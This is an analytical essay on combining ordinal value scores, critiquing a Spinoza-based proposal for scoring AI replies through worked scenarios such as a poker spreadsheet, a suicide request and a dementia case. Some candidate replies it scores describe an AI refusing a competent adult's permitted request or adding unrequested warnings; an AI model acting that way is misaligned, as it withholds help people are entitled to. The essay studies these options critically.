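# Scoring AI actions on affect, freedom and relational dimensions: what ordinal value profiles can and cannot do

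## Value profiles and what their numbers can mean

A value profile lists the scores of one possible action, one for each value that somebody considers relevant to the choice. Each score is a signed whole number. The sign shows whether the action is good or bad in that respect, and a larger size means it is more so. One self-published proposal, based on Spinoza's philosophy, profiles AI systems' responses this way.

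An invented example will do for a start. A woman shows an AI assistant the manuscript of her first novel and asks whether it is ready for literary agents. It isn't, quite. The assistant could send a warm reply, which praises the book and claims to see no problems with it, or a frank reply, which names the weak chapters and kindly suggests a revision. Both leave the decision to her. Someone scores the two replies from −3 to +3 on three values:

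| | Comfort | Freedom | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm reply | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| Frank reply | +1 | +1 | +2 |

The warm reply scores higher on comfort, the frank reply scores higher on honesty, and they tie on freedom, but the assistant still has to send something. Adding the scores gives 3 for the warm reply and 4 for the frank one. The central problem with value profiles is whether that one-point lead means anything and, if it doesn't, whether a profile can still support a choice.

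Three separate scores show the reasons for a judgment, which a single verdict would hide. An auditor who thinks the warm reply is worse than slightly dishonest can dispute that one cell of the table, while another may accept every cell but argue that comfort should count for more. Adding the scores together would also hide differences between replies, since a total of 4 could equally come from a reply with +3 on comfort, +3 on freedom and −2 on honesty, which few people would call equivalent to the frank reply. Waters, Mapp and Honenberger (2024), in *Decisional value scores*, propose scoring a system's decisions separately on values such as transparency and fairness, partly because using a metric requires people to state their standard, and partly because the same standard can then apply to a human, a machine or both working together. They concede that people may never agree on what the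 ethical concepts mean and that most such metrics are only proxies for something richer, and both problems also apply to value profiles.

### What may be done to the numbers

In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether human sensation could be measured. Its members disagreed about as much at the end as at the start, mainly because they meant different things by "measurement". In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) responded by arguing that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by how far the numbers on a scale can be changed while the scale still serves its purpose.

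Replacing the numbers on an ordinal scale with others in the same order is relabelling and changes no information. Stevens's example of such a scale is the hardness of minerals. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, uses the air-quality scale of some cities, which runs from 1 for unhealthy air to 5 for excellent air, and notes that the cities could just as well use 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23.

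An interval scale is more restrictive. Equal differences between its numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured, so one may only multiply every number by the same positive constant and add the same constant to each (x′ = ax + b). Temperature is the standard example. The steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are equal, and they stay equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings become 50, 68 and 86. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as warm" as 10, since 68 is not twice 50. Claims about ratios need a ratio scale, on which one may only multiply by a positive constant (x′ = ax). Length has such a scale, so a plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

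Marichal calls a statement about measurements *meaningful* if switching between acceptable versions of the scale never changes whether it is true. On an ordinal scale, "the frank reply is more honest than the warm one" is meaningful, but "the frank reply has the higher total" may not be.

A test at the end of Stevens's paper shows why. If a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes all its values, it is not even an interval scale. Suppose the person who scored the two replies had only words to go by, with 1 for "slightly", 2 for "clearly" and 3 for "strongly". Those words don't make "strongly" exactly three times "slightly", so the numbers 1, 8 and 27 would record the same judgments. Cubing the scores in the table gives the warm reply 27, 1 and −1, which add up to 27, and the frank reply 1, 1 and 8, which add up to 10. The frank reply led by one point before and now trails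 by 17, although the judgments are the same.

Averages have the same problem as totals. *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) compares the pair (3, 5), whose average is 4, with the pair (1, 8), whose average is 4.5. Relabeling 3 as 4 and 5 as 7, with 1 and 8 unchanged, preserves the order of the scores but changes the averages to 5.5 and 4.5, which reverses the ranking of the pairs.

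Stevens noted that most of the scales psychologists used widely and effectively were ordinal and that, strictly speaking, they should not have computed means from them. But the practice often led to fruitful results, and he saw little point in outlawing it. The error depends on how unequal the steps are. This is a reasonable defence of adding up scores, at least for a scorer with some grounds for thinking the steps are roughly equal, but it gives little support to a decision that depends entirely on one point.

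### What a meaningful zero adds

The scale from −3 to +3 is not purely ordinal, because renumbering it from 1 to 7 would lose the information that −1 is bad. Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon (2014), in *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features*, argue that a preference ordering alone cannot express whether an option is good or bad in itself. Sometimes the best option available is still harmful, and sometimes even the worst is somewhat desirable. A scale needs a fixed neutral point to record this. If the two replies had scored −3 and −1 on honesty, the frank one would still have been more honest, but the assistant would have had a reason to look for a third reply.

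A neutral zero doesn't require equal steps. *Bi-capacities* (2007) uses the term "bipolar" for scales that run from bad to good through a neutral value, and one of its examples uses words instead of numbers: very bad, bad, medium, good, excellent. A signed ordinal score is this kind of scale. It falls between Stevens's types because any relabelling must keep the order and leave zero at zero.

Cubing does both, so a meaningful zero does not fix the totals above. It does support a rule such as "send no reply with a negative score on honesty", which excludes the warm reply however one stretches the steps between scores. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, also rely on a neutral point when they define combining several moral values into one. Their definition requires that adding a neutral consideration leave the overall value unchanged and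 that adding a good one raise it, conditions that cannot be stated on a scale without a zero.

If the steps of a scale are already equal, fixing a neutral level at zero makes statements such as "twice as good" meaningful. *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria* (2008) starts from an interval scale for each criterion and turns it into a ratio scale in this way. But writing 0 in the middle of a seven-point scale does not make its steps equal.

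### Dominance, weighted sums and priorities

One action *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Neither of the two replies dominates the other. Suppose the assistant also considered a curt reply, which lists the same faults without a kind word and scores −2 on comfort, +1 on freedom and +2 on honesty. The frank reply dominates it, so the assistant can drop it. Dominance uses only the order within each dimension, so any relabelling that preserves this order leaves the result unchanged. But dominance can't rank two actions when each scores higher than the other on some dimension, which is when people most want help.

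A *weighted sum* always gives an answer, even if the answer is sometimes a tie. Each score is multiplied by the weight of its dimension, and the results are added:

S(a) = w₁x₁(a) + w₂x₂(a) + … + wₙxₙ(a)

Here xᵢ(a) is the score of action *a* on dimension *i*, and wᵢ is the weight of that dimension. If comfort has a weight of 2 and the other two dimensions each have a weight of 1, the warm reply gets 2 × 3 + 1 − 1 = 6 and the frank reply gets 2 × 1 + 1 + 2 = 5. The warm reply now scores higher, though it scored lower with equal weights.

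The *lexicographic rule* compares actions the way a dictionary orders words. It starts with the most important dimension and goes to the next only if there is a tie. Suppose freedom ranks first, honesty second and comfort third. The replies tie on freedom at +1, so honesty decides, and the frank reply wins by +2 to −1. Cubing the scores doesn't change this result, because the rule depends only on which of two scores is higher. But the ranking of the dimensions has to come from somewhere other than the scores, and the warm reply would win if comfort ranked above honesty.

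These last two rules differ on *compensation*, that is, whether a gain on one dimension can make up for a loss on another. A weighted sum allows it, at a rate set by the weights. With a weight of 2 on comfort and 1 on honesty, one step of comfort offsets two steps of honesty, so the warm reply's comfort can make up for its being misleading. The lexicographic rule allows no such trade. If honesty outranks comfort, a reply that is one step more honest beats a reply that is six steps more comforting, the full width of the scale. Some people will object to trading honesty for comfort at all, and others to letting a slight gain in honesty outweigh any amount of distress.

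Baum and Slavkovik have a case in which the choice of rule matters even though the scores are as simple as they could be. A content-moderation system must decide whether to censor a news post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. Baum and Slavkovik mark each option as favourable, neutral or unfavourable on three factors:

| | Photo of a naked child | Public domain | Historical document |
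|---|---|---|---|
| Censor | + | neutral | − |
| Leave online | − | + | + |

Counting the plus signs gives 1 for censoring and 2 for leaving the post online. Baum and Slavkovik then try a priority rule that uses only each option's mark on its most decisive factor. If that factor is the photo's historical importance for censoring and the child's nakedness for leaving the post online, both options get "−" and tie. A lexicographic rule would instead apply the same order of factors to both options. It would favor censoring if the child's nakedness came first and leaving the post online if history came first. So the same six marks can yield "leave it", "censor it" or a tie. The table supports Baum and Slavkovik's view that choosing a way to combine values is itself a moral decision, not a neutral technical step.

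### Equal steps and a shared scale

In the novelist's case, the warm reply is two steps ahead on comfort and the frank reply is three steps ahead on honesty, so the unweighted total favors the frank reply. This result assumes that steps are the same size everywhere on a given dimension, so that going from −1 to 0 on honesty is worth as much as going from +1 to +2. It also assumes that a step on honesty is worth as much as a step on comfort. Either assumption can hold without the other, though critics and defenders of scoring often treat them as a single question of whether scores are "comparable".

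A parcel's length and weight are both measured in equal steps, but we can't find out by measuring them how many centimetres make up for a kilogram. A courier who wants to combine them into one price has to set a rate for each. Those rates depend on the units, so if the courier switches from centimetres to inches, the charge per unit of length has to change too, or the ranking of parcels by price may change. In the same way, a weighting of 2 on comfort has no definite meaning until someone has decided how big a step of comfort is.

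The reverse case is a shared scale without equal steps. Dubois and colleagues imagine Lucy, who is short of money and plans to spend the summer at home. Her brother invites her to stay at his splendid estate on the Riviera, where the only drawback is a mildly annoying sister-in-law. A dominance rule that compares advantages with advantages and drawbacks with drawbacks can't decide between the two options, since the Riviera has more of both. Most people would expect Lucy to go. To conclude this, they only need to rank a strong attraction above a mild nuisance on a common scale of importance, without knowing how far apart the two are.

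Orderings of this kind are coarse. Another of their characters, Luc, is choosing between two holidays. One has beautiful landscapes, but it is expensive and the airline has a terrible reputation. The other has a tennis court, a pool and a disco, but is in a non-democratic region. Luc regards the three amenities as minor and everything else as about equally important. If he compares only the strongest advantage and the strongest drawback of each holiday, he picks the first and ignores its second strong drawback.

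Marichal and Mesiar study which ways of computing one overall number from ordinal scores give comparisons that survive relabelling. If all the dimensions share one ordinal scale, any relabelling applies to all of them, and the minimum, maximum and median survive. They give different results for the two replies: the frank one has the higher minimum (+1 against −1), the warm one has the higher maximum (+3 against +2), and the medians tie at +1. If each dimension has its own ordinal scale, we can relabel honesty without relabelling comfort. On scales without a fixed top and bottom, the overall number can then depend on only one dimension if its comparisons are to survive. (Fixed end points, such as −3 and +3, allow some exceptions at the extremes.) This limit applies only to overall numbers. The lexicographic rule ranks replies without computing one, so it can use every dimension and still survive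 separate relabellings.

Anyone who wants an overall number that reflects several values therefore has to put them on a common scale first. *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales* (2008) treats this as a precondition for modelling preferences with an overall utility. Each attribute has to be converted into the same kind of quantity, such as a degree of satisfaction, before they are combined. Some philosophers doubt that this is always possible, and call values incommensurable when they share no common unit. Even where a common scale is possible, using the same seven numbers in every column doesn't create one. A person who writes +2 under both honesty and comfort may mean that the two are equally good, or only that each is "clearly" good by the standards of its own column.

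## A profile of affect, freedom and relationship for AI responses

The Spinoza-based proposal comes from one person, who posts as jeff h 1 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. The author's website, Ethics Exposed, turns Baruch Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677) into linked pages where readers can hover over a reference to reread a definition. The author plans to train a language model on this version of the *Ethics* and place it inside a larger AI system, with authority to judge the system's inputs and outputs. The model would need a way to compare possible replies, and the author proposes value profiles for this purpose.

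Nobody seems to have tested the plan. *Intrinsic Alignment Through Spinozist Metaphysics* describes it as conceptual and asks for collaborators. LessWrong rejected the post with an automated notice citing reliance on text from language models, a reason unrelated to whether the scores work. In the closest thing to a trial, the author, jeff h 1, informally had Claude, Anthropic's language model, apply the values to some difficult conversations and found the results encouraging. But Claude had not received the proposed training, and the post mentions no independent judge.

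In Spinoza's *Ethics*, an *adequate idea* is roughly a clear and complete understanding of something, whereas inadequate ideas come from hearsay and chance experience. An *affect* is roughly an emotion. Joy is a passage to greater perfection, which the author equates with power of understanding, and sadness is a passage to less. Affects are *active* when they arise from a person's own adequate ideas and *passive* when they depend on outside causes. Someone who snaps back at an insult is passive, while someone who answers from an understanding of why the other person is angry is active. Spinoza thought that everything has causes, so by freedom he meant self-determination, in which a being's own nature and understanding determine what it does. He also held that people necessarily agree insofar as they live by reason, and the author draws on this for the idea that an AI should treat its users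 as rational beings.

According to a summary of the *Ethics* by the reference publisher EBSCO, the main criticism of Spinoza's method is that he tries to derive ethical truths by logic. jeff h 1 doesn't claim that Spinoza was right. The method is attractive because its arguments come in numbered steps, so a critic can point to the exact step that fails. However, the author added the scores, which don't come from Spinoza's proofs.

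### Five dimensions and a total

In the first version of the scoring system, *Spinozist Value Graph*, each possible action gets five scores:

| Dimension | Question about the action | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does it increase or decrease adequate understanding? | −3 to +3 |
| Affect (source) | Does it come from the AI's own understanding, or is the AI reacting to outside pressure? | −2 to +2 |
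| Affect (valence) | Does it lead toward joy and flourishing, or toward sadness and harm? | −3 to +3 |
| Freedom | Does it increase or decrease the capacity for self-determination? | −3 to +3 |
| Relational | Does it treat the other as a rational being? | −3 to +2 |

The author gives the total range as −14 to +13, the sums of the lowest and highest scores. The ranges appear under the heading "Weights", but the author doesn't multiply any score by a weight. The dimensions are still weighted unequally, because those with wider ranges can change the total more.

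Suppose two replies are alike except that one gets the top score on Relational and 0 on Freedom, while the other gets the top score on Freedom and 0 on Relational. The first gains 2 points and the second gains 3. The second wins because the positive side of the Freedom scale is one step longer, even though nobody has argued that freedom matters more than relationship.

The same point holds for any set of positive scores. Write p for how far an action gets toward the top of a dimension, from 0 at neutral to 1 at the maximum. The total is then

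3p(knowledge) + 2p(source) + 3p(valence) + 3p(freedom) + 2p(relational)

and the multipliers are weights in all but name. On the negative side, Relational has a multiplier of 3 instead of 2, so the worst betrayal of a relationship costs more than the fullest engagement earns. There may be a good reason for this, since many people would say that betraying someone is worse than engaging with them is good. But the author doesn't give one, and doesn't treat harm and flourishing the same way: both ends of the valence scale are three steps from zero.

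The author could reply that the ranges are deliberate, and that even perfect engagement with a user does less good than a major increase in freedom. That position would be coherent, but it would require one step on Relational to be worth as much as one step on Freedom, and the score descriptions don't establish such a shared scale. The author does call the values a starting point that experiments could adjust.

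Scoring a value on more than one dimension also gives it hidden weight. Affect appears twice, so it can contribute 5 of the 13 possible positive points, while Knowledge can contribute only 3. This is odd in a system whose author holds that everything Spinoza values reduces to power of understanding.

### Three cases instead of a total

The later version, *Spinozist AI*, drops the total and replaces the Knowledge score with a short text, the "Master Assessment", on whether the action promotes adequate ideas and how confident the assessor is. The four remaining scores (source, valence, freedom and relational) each have a brief description and a citation of the *Ethics*. A profile in that order might be (2, 1, 3, 2).

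The author divides these four dimensions into root and downstream. Affect (source) and Relational are root dimensions because they concern where an action comes from and how it treats the other person. Affect (valence) is downstream because it concerns effects. Freedom seems to be downstream too, because when an action scores negatively on Affect (source), Freedom and Relational, the author counts only Affect (source) and Relational as root failures.

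For the details of the comparison rule the author refers to a section called "A.5". Searches turned up no public copy of it, so the rule here is a reconstruction from six worked scenarios. It has three cases:

- If all the candidate actions have only positive scores, the sizes of the scores decide.
- If one action has only positive scores and its rivals each have a negative somewhere, the all-positive action wins, however high the rivals score elsewhere.
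- If every action has a negative score, the assessor first looks at where the negatives fall, and a root failure counts as worse than a downstream one. The assessor then asks which action better suits the actual nature and situation of the person affected. Finally, the assessor flags any contested judgment on which the recommendation depends.

The author calls this a lexicographic rule, but it isn't quite the usual kind, which compares dimensions one after another, as in dictionary order. This rule first screens actions for any negative score. The sizes of the scores matter only if several actions remain.

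This has a clear advantage over a total. The second case depends only on the signs of the scores, so stretching the steps between them can't change the result as long as zero stays where it is. An AI also can't make up for a betrayal with enough comfort. The author writes that magnitudes across the boundary between positive and negative "are not fungible".

The drawback of the three-case rule is that a single −1 can outweigh everything else. Suppose a user has a job interview tomorrow. The assistant could send a generic list of tips, with the profile (1, 1, 1, 1), or run a mock interview based on the user's CV, with the profile (2, 3, 3, −1). The mock interview would help far more but would be slightly brusque. The rule picks the generic tips, even though their total is 4 and the mock interview's is 7.

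A defender of the rule would probably say the assistant should run the mock interview more politely. The author strongly emphasizes generating better candidates, and on that reading the rule is mostly advice to keep generating replies until one has no negative scores. This is sensible when the flaw is in the tone, but it helps less when the flaw is part of what makes the reply useful, as when a user needs to hear something unwelcome and any honest answer will hurt.

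Treating Freedom as a downstream dimension has a stranger consequence. An action with the profile (2, 1, −3, 2) and one with (2, 2, 2, −1) both have a negative score, so the third case applies. Its first step ranks the first action higher, even though that action severely reduces someone's freedom, because the second has a slight failure on a root dimension. The later steps might reverse this ranking, but it is a surprising starting point for a system based on a philosopher who cared so much about freedom.

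### The job offers and the poker player

In the career scenario, a user is choosing between a promotion at their current company and an offer from a startup, where the work is more interesting but less stable. The assistant could go straight to the tradeoffs, such as pay, stability and what the user would learn. Or it could first ask what the user values most at this point in life and then use the answer to discuss the offers.

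| | Source | Valence | Freedom | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss the tradeoffs | +2 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Ask about values first | +2 | +1 | +3 | +2 |

Both replies score positive on every dimension, so the first case applies and the comparison depends on the sizes of the scores. Asking about values scores one step higher on Freedom and the same on everything else. The author reasons that a decision based on the user's own stated values comes from within the user, while a ready-made list of tradeoffs leaves open what the user is trying to achieve.

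The result depends on that one cell. A second assessor might think that a clear list of tradeoffs gives the user just as much control, score both replies +3, and get a tie. The tie wouldn't matter much in practice, because the reply that the author presents as the winner does some of each. It asks about the user's priorities and then offers to go through the tradeoffs first if the user prefers, so perhaps neither candidate was the best answer.

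The poker scenario is more controversial. A user plans to leave a stable software job next month to play poker professionally. They have thought about it for two years, saved enough to live on for eighteen months, played part-time with good results and talked it through with their partner. They want a spreadsheet to track sessions, bankroll, variance (the swings in a player's results) and tax. The author considers three replies:

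| | Source | Valence | Freedom | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help as asked, with a note on tax | +2 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Help, but add a paragraph of concern about the plan | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Decline, or point the user to help for gambling addiction | −2 | −2 | −3 | −3 |

The second case applies, and helping as asked wins. To the objection that the assistant should have warned the user about the risks, the author answers that an AI should not optimize a competent adult's life against that person's own reasoning. Many people would agree, but others would say that a good friend mentions the failure rate once and then helps with the spreadsheet.

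The comparison rule can't settle this disagreement, because the scores already reflect the author's answer to it. The paragraph of concern gets −1 on source because the author attributes it to the AI's discomfort with the decision. But a user can't see where the paragraph came from, and the same words might come from a sound understanding of how often professional players fail. Someone who believes that, and who thinks the information helps people decide for themselves, might score this reply (1, 0, 1, 1). With no negative score, it would still rank below helping as asked, at (2, 1, 2, 2), but the difference would be one of degree rather than a categorical failure.

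The user asked for the spreadsheet to include tax, but the tax note also warns about quarterly payments and suggests finding an accountant, which the user didn't request. The author approves of both additions and rejects a reply that leaves tax out, calling the omission a Relational failure without scoring the reply. The author therefore treats some unrequested advice as a duty and some as an intrusion, on the grounds that tax affects the design of the spreadsheet and the wisdom of quitting doesn't. This is a judgment about relevance, made before any scores are assigned.

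### Winners that almost any rule would pick

Three more scenarios follow the same pattern as the poker case. In the first, a user in despair asks for suicide methods. The AI can provide them, refuse with a scripted hotline message, or refuse and ask what has brought the user to this point. In the second, a user argues that Spinoza's own principles oblige the AI to help with something harmful. The AI can comply, cite a policy, or explain what is wrong with the argument. In the third, a lonely user has come to treat the AI as the only relationship that works. The AI can simply chat about the user's weekend, refuse to talk until the user seeks professional help, or be honest about its limits and then talk about the weekend.

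With these three, the profiles in five of the six scenarios are as follows:

| Scenario | Winner | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Two job offers | (2, 1, 3, 2) | (2, 1, 2, 2) |
| Request for suicide methods | (2, 3, 2, 2) | (−2, −3, −3, −3) and (−2, −1, 0, −1) |
| Argument from Spinoza for a harmful request | (2, 1, 2, 2) | (−2, −3, −3, −3) and (0, 0, 0, −2) |
| Poker spreadsheet | (2, 1, 2, 2) | (−1, 0, −1, −1) and (−2, −2, −3, −3) |
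| Lonely user | (2, 1, 1, 2) | (−1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −2, 0, −2) |

In all five scenarios, the winning reply dominates every other reply. The same reply would therefore win under a weighted sum with any positive weights, or under a lexicographic comparison of the dimensions in any order. The unweighted totals in the poker scenario, for instance, are 7, −3 and −10.

This undercuts the author's claim that, in the suicide scenario, the rule diverges sharply from maximizing utility because it refuses to set gains on one dimension against failures on another. The winning reply totals 9, against −11 and −4 for its rivals, so adding the scores would also select it, and the rivals have no gains to set against their failures. To tell the two methods apart, the author would need a scenario more like the job interview, where the all-positive reply is mediocre and its rival is excellent apart from one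 flaw.

The author acknowledges that some of the rivals aren't serious options. The list includes providing suicide methods only to show the structure of the comparison, and an AI in a real conversation would normally reject that option without scoring it. The author also stresses that the second case helps only if the AI thinks of an all-positive reply. Otherwise it has to choose between two bad options, and the user's framing shapes the whole comparison. On this account, the outcome depends mostly on which options the AI thinks of and which it rejects before scoring.

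Dominance also only compares a reply with the others on the list. In the suicide scenario, none of the three replies combines a personal conversation with the number of a crisis line. The winning reply gives no number, and the hotline appears only in a scripted message, as an example of treating a person like a case. A reply that did both might well have scored as high as the winner or higher, so the comparison doesn't show that the winner is the best possible reply.

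Oddly, every winning reply in the table scores exactly +2 on both source and Relational, in situations as different as a spreadsheet request and a suicidal crisis. The losing replies range from −3 to +2 on these two dimensions. For the winning replies, little would change if the author replaced the root scores with a simple "pass".

### One feature, several scores

*Intrinsic Alignment Through Spinozist Metaphysics* argues that the dimensions express a single scale and "rise and fall together", rather than being separate values to trade against one another.

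If that were strictly true, one score would be enough. Adding up several would be like marking an essay for clarity, readability and being easy to follow. This would do no harm if all the marks put the essays in the same order, since the total would too. It becomes a problem when only some dimensions overlap, because whatever those dimensions share is counted more than once.

For example, the paragraph of concern in the poker scenario gets −1 on source because it comes from the AI's reservations, −1 on Freedom because it puts pressure on a decision the user has already made, and −1 on Relational because it treats two years of thought as needing the AI's input. All three scores describe the same unrequested paragraph, so adding them up would subtract three points for it. The three-case rule is more robust here because one negative score already ranks a reply below an all-positive one, and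 two more don't change that.

Overlap also makes it hard to know which dimension a score belongs to. In the career scenario, all four scores for the winning reply rest on roughly the same fact, that the assistant bases the discussion on what the user values. The author gives the extra point to Freedom. But asking people what they care about also treats them as rational beings, so the point could just as well have gone to Relational. The choice makes no difference with these two candidates, but it could in a closer comparison or if one dimension took priority over the other.

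Some profiles in the scenarios also mix positive and negative scores. Chatting with the lonely user about the weekend scores +1 on valence and −1 on every other dimension, because the conversation feels supportive but reinforces the user's dependence. Refusing to talk until the user seeks professional help scores +1 on source and −2 on valence.

Spinoza's theory can accommodate the first of these, a reply that is reactive but pleasant, because it allows for passive joys. *Spinozist Value Graph* ranks them below active joys and above sadness. The second is harder to explain because the paper also states that there is no active sadness. The two affect scores are probably about different minds. Source measures whether the AI acts from understanding, while valence mostly measures how the user fares, and an AI can understand a situation well and still make someone miserable. If so, the connection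 Spinoza draws between activity and joy within one mind gives no reason to expect the two scores to rise and fall together.

An assessor has to score one reply at a time, so if understanding, joy and freedom can conflict within a reply, the system needs a way to handle those conflicts. It can't rely on the three converging in the long run, even if they do. The author could still hold that they converge, and the note on the chat about the weekend suggests this view, since it places the drawback outside the current turn.

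### Changes in what the numbers stand for

The score labels changed between the two versions. In the first, +2 on source means "fully active" and is the highest score available. In the later one, +2 means "moderately active", while −2 still means "fully reactive". On relational, +2 likewise changed from full to moderate engagement with a fellow rational being.

The labels for intermediate scores have also changed. In the first version, 1 means "moderate" and +2 has no description on the longer scales. In the scenarios, 1 usually means weak, 2 moderate and 3 strong. An assessor who considers a reply moderately active would therefore score it +1 using the first version and +2 using the scenarios.

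This relabelling would be harmless if everyone switched at the same time, but anyone comparing old profiles with new ones would see an improvement where only the wording had changed. The end points of the source scale are also unclear now. "Fully reactive" leaves no room below −2, but "moderately active" suggests that a +3 exists, although no reply in the six scenarios scores +3 on source. If it does exist, the maximum source score has risen from 2 to 3, which also increases the dimension's hidden weight in any total.

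The drift doesn't affect the winners in the five scenarios above, because dominance depends only on the order of the scores within each dimension. It would matter more near zero, where the three-case rule is most sensitive. When the AI answers the argument from Spinoza by citing a policy, the author gives the reply 0 on source and describes it as "neutral-to-weakly-reactive". In the poker scenario, "weakly reactive" is −1. The difference doesn't matter here, since the policy citation also has −2 on Relational, but for another reply it could determine whether there is a categorical failure.

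### Zeros and split leads

The six published scenarios don't show what happens to a reply with a zero and no negative score, because every profile in them with a zero also has a negative score. Such replies would be very common in ordinary use.

Suppose a user asks how many grams there are in an ounce. A short, correct answer is useful but hardly affects the user's self-determination, so its profile might be (2, 2, 0, 2). A slightly tedious lesson on converting units would make the user a little more independent and score (1, 1, 1, 1). If "all-positive" allows zeros, the two replies are compared by the size of their scores, and the short answer has the higher total, 6 to 4. If "all-positive" means that every score must be above zero, only the lesson qualifies, and it may win regardless of the totals. An AI that followed the stricter reading would have a reason to add a bit of empowerment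 to every reply, whether or not anyone wanted it.

The first case, where the sizes of the scores are supposed to decide between all-positive replies, also has a gap. The author's only example has two replies that differ on a single dimension. A third reply to the user with the two job offers might first ease the user's worry about making the wrong choice, then go through the tradeoffs. If it scored (2, 2, 2, 2), it would be ahead of the winning reply, (2, 1, 3, 2), on valence and behind it on Freedom.

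Both replies total 8. They also tie on the two root dimensions, so prioritising root dimensions over downstream ones doesn't separate them. Comparing the dimensions in the author's order would favour the reassuring reply, because valence comes before Freedom, but nothing suggests that the author meant the list as a ranking. An assessor would have to decide without the scores whether a step of joy is worth more than a step of freedom, although the scores were supposed to help with that kind of question.

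### Whether the numbers are meant to decide

*Spinozist Value Graph* gives a general answer to objections like these in a note under its scores, which it calls "heuristic, not algorithmic". On this view, a Spinozist mind would see what to do by understanding the situation, not by calculating, and would use the numbers only to spell out the conclusion it was already reaching.

This is a good answer to anyone who takes the total too seriously. The unequal ranges matter less if nobody is supposed to act on the difference between an 8 and a 7. The answer also fits the author's use of the scores as part of a written record, next to the Master Assessment and the contested judgments. A critic who thinks the poker player deserved a warning can find the exact cells to dispute.

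It is less convincing as a defence of the later version, where one negative score can exclude an otherwise good reply, so the difference between 0 and −1 matters a great deal. If the scores determine the AI's decision, the meaning of zero and the wording of each level need to be settled in advance. If they only record a decision the AI has already made, they can make its reasons easier to inspect, but they can't serve as a check on it. An AI that had misjudged the lonely user could produce an equally tidy profile for the wrong reply.

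The author seems aware of the temptation to score the winning reply too generously. That reply to the lonely user gets only +1 on valence and +1 on freedom, and the author explains that strongly positive scores across the board would have done more to make the framework look competent than to reflect the situation. The author deserves credit for this restraint, though it comes from the person doing the scoring and not from the rule.

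A basic test would have people score the replies without knowing which one the author prefers, and would include cases where no reply dominates. Whether language models can score values consistently is a separate question. *Spinozist AI* ends by leaving open whether a model trained on Spinoza would write replies like the winning ones. Even if it did, this would be little evidence for the three-case rule, because simple addition also picks the author's preferred option in all six scenarios. That option dominates its rivals in every scenario except the one where a son asks whether to lie to his mother, who has dementia.

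## One dementia case under six comparison rules

In the remaining scenario of *Spinozist AI*, an elderly woman with dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died two years ago. Whenever her son tells her the truth, she grieves as if for the first time, then forgets. He asks the AI whether he should lie to her. The author, jeff h 1, scores two options. The son could tell her the truth each time or use "gentle redirection", which here means a comforting fiction that keeps her calm.

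| | Source | Valence | Freedom | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | +2 | −3 | 0 | +2 |
| Gentle redirection | +1 | +2 | +1 | −1 |

Telling the truth scores well on source and Relational because it comes from a principle of honesty and treats the mother as a rational being. It gets −3 on valence because the grief it causes achieves nothing, and 0 on Freedom because she can't do anything with the information. Redirection spares her the grief and protects what calm she has left, but it gets −1 on Relational because it doesn't engage her reason. In its reply to the son, the AI calls redirection "defensible and probably kind", acknowledges that it has real drawbacks and leaves the decision to him.

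Telling the truth ranks higher on both root dimensions, while redirection ranks higher on both downstream ones. The claim in *Intrinsic Alignment Through Spinozist Metaphysics* that the dimensions rise and fall together therefore doesn't hold for these two actions.

### Five general rules

Dominance therefore can't rank the two actions. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, argue that any systematic account of how separate values add up to an overall one has to begin with dominance, which they call Strong Pareto, and they defend it against recent counterexamples. But the son needs a further rule to compare these two actions.

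The equal-weight sum gives 2 − 3 + 0 + 2 = 1 for truth and 1 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 3 for redirection, so redirection wins by two points.

Under a lexicographic rule, the first dimension decides the case, because the two actions don't tie on any dimension. Truth wins if source or Relational comes first, and redirection wins if valence or Freedom does. The four dimensions can be ordered in 24 ways, and each action wins in 12.

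Another rule is to count the dimensions on which each action is ahead. Each is ahead on two, so they tie. This rule treats the one-step difference on source as equal to the five-step difference on valence, so the mother's repeated grief matters no more than a slight difference in where the son's action comes from.

Voting theory offers a more refined way of counting. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) treats each dimension as a voter who ranks the options. One way to turn such a ranking into numbers is the Borda score, which gives an option one point for every alternative that does worse on that dimension. With two options, this is the same as counting wins. But suppose the son also considers leaving the room whenever his mother asks, with the profile (−1, −2, −1, −3). This upsets her less than the news does but is otherwise worse than both alternatives.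 The Borda totals are now 5 for truth, 6 for redirection and 1 for leaving the room. Adding an option that nobody would recommend has broken the tie between truth and redirection, although their profiles are unchanged. Hedden and Nebel warn that enriching an ordinal scale in this way involves arbitrariness.

The fifth rule picks the action whose worst score is higher. Truth's worst is −3 and redirection's is −1, so redirection wins. This cautious rule makes sense if the son mainly wants to avoid something terrible. But it ignores almost everything else in the table, so redirection would still win if it scored −1 on all four dimensions.

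### Whether the proposal overrides its own priority

The sixth rule is the proposal's own three-case rule. Both actions have a negative score, so the third case applies. Truth's only negative score is on valence, a downstream dimension, while redirection's is on Relational, a root dimension, so the first step ranks truth higher. The author writes that this ordering is "not negotiable within the comparison" and that nobody may trade it off against the sizes of the scores.

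The author then recommends redirection. The second step uses Spinoza's claim that what is useful to a being depends on its actual nature. Honesty about a death normally helps because the listener can take it in over time, and in Spinoza's terms grief stops being a passion once the person forms a clear idea of it. The mother can't hold on to that idea, so each telling produces the grief without the understanding. For the same reason, the false impressions that redirection creates can't build on one another and distort her wider thinking. The son can still protect her general calm. In the third step, the author notes that all this depends on judging her to be a rational being with damaged capacity, not a different kind of being.

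An ordinary lexicographic rule would have stopped at the first step, because that step didn't end in a tie. The final recommendation contradicted the first step's result, so the later steps overrode the priority.

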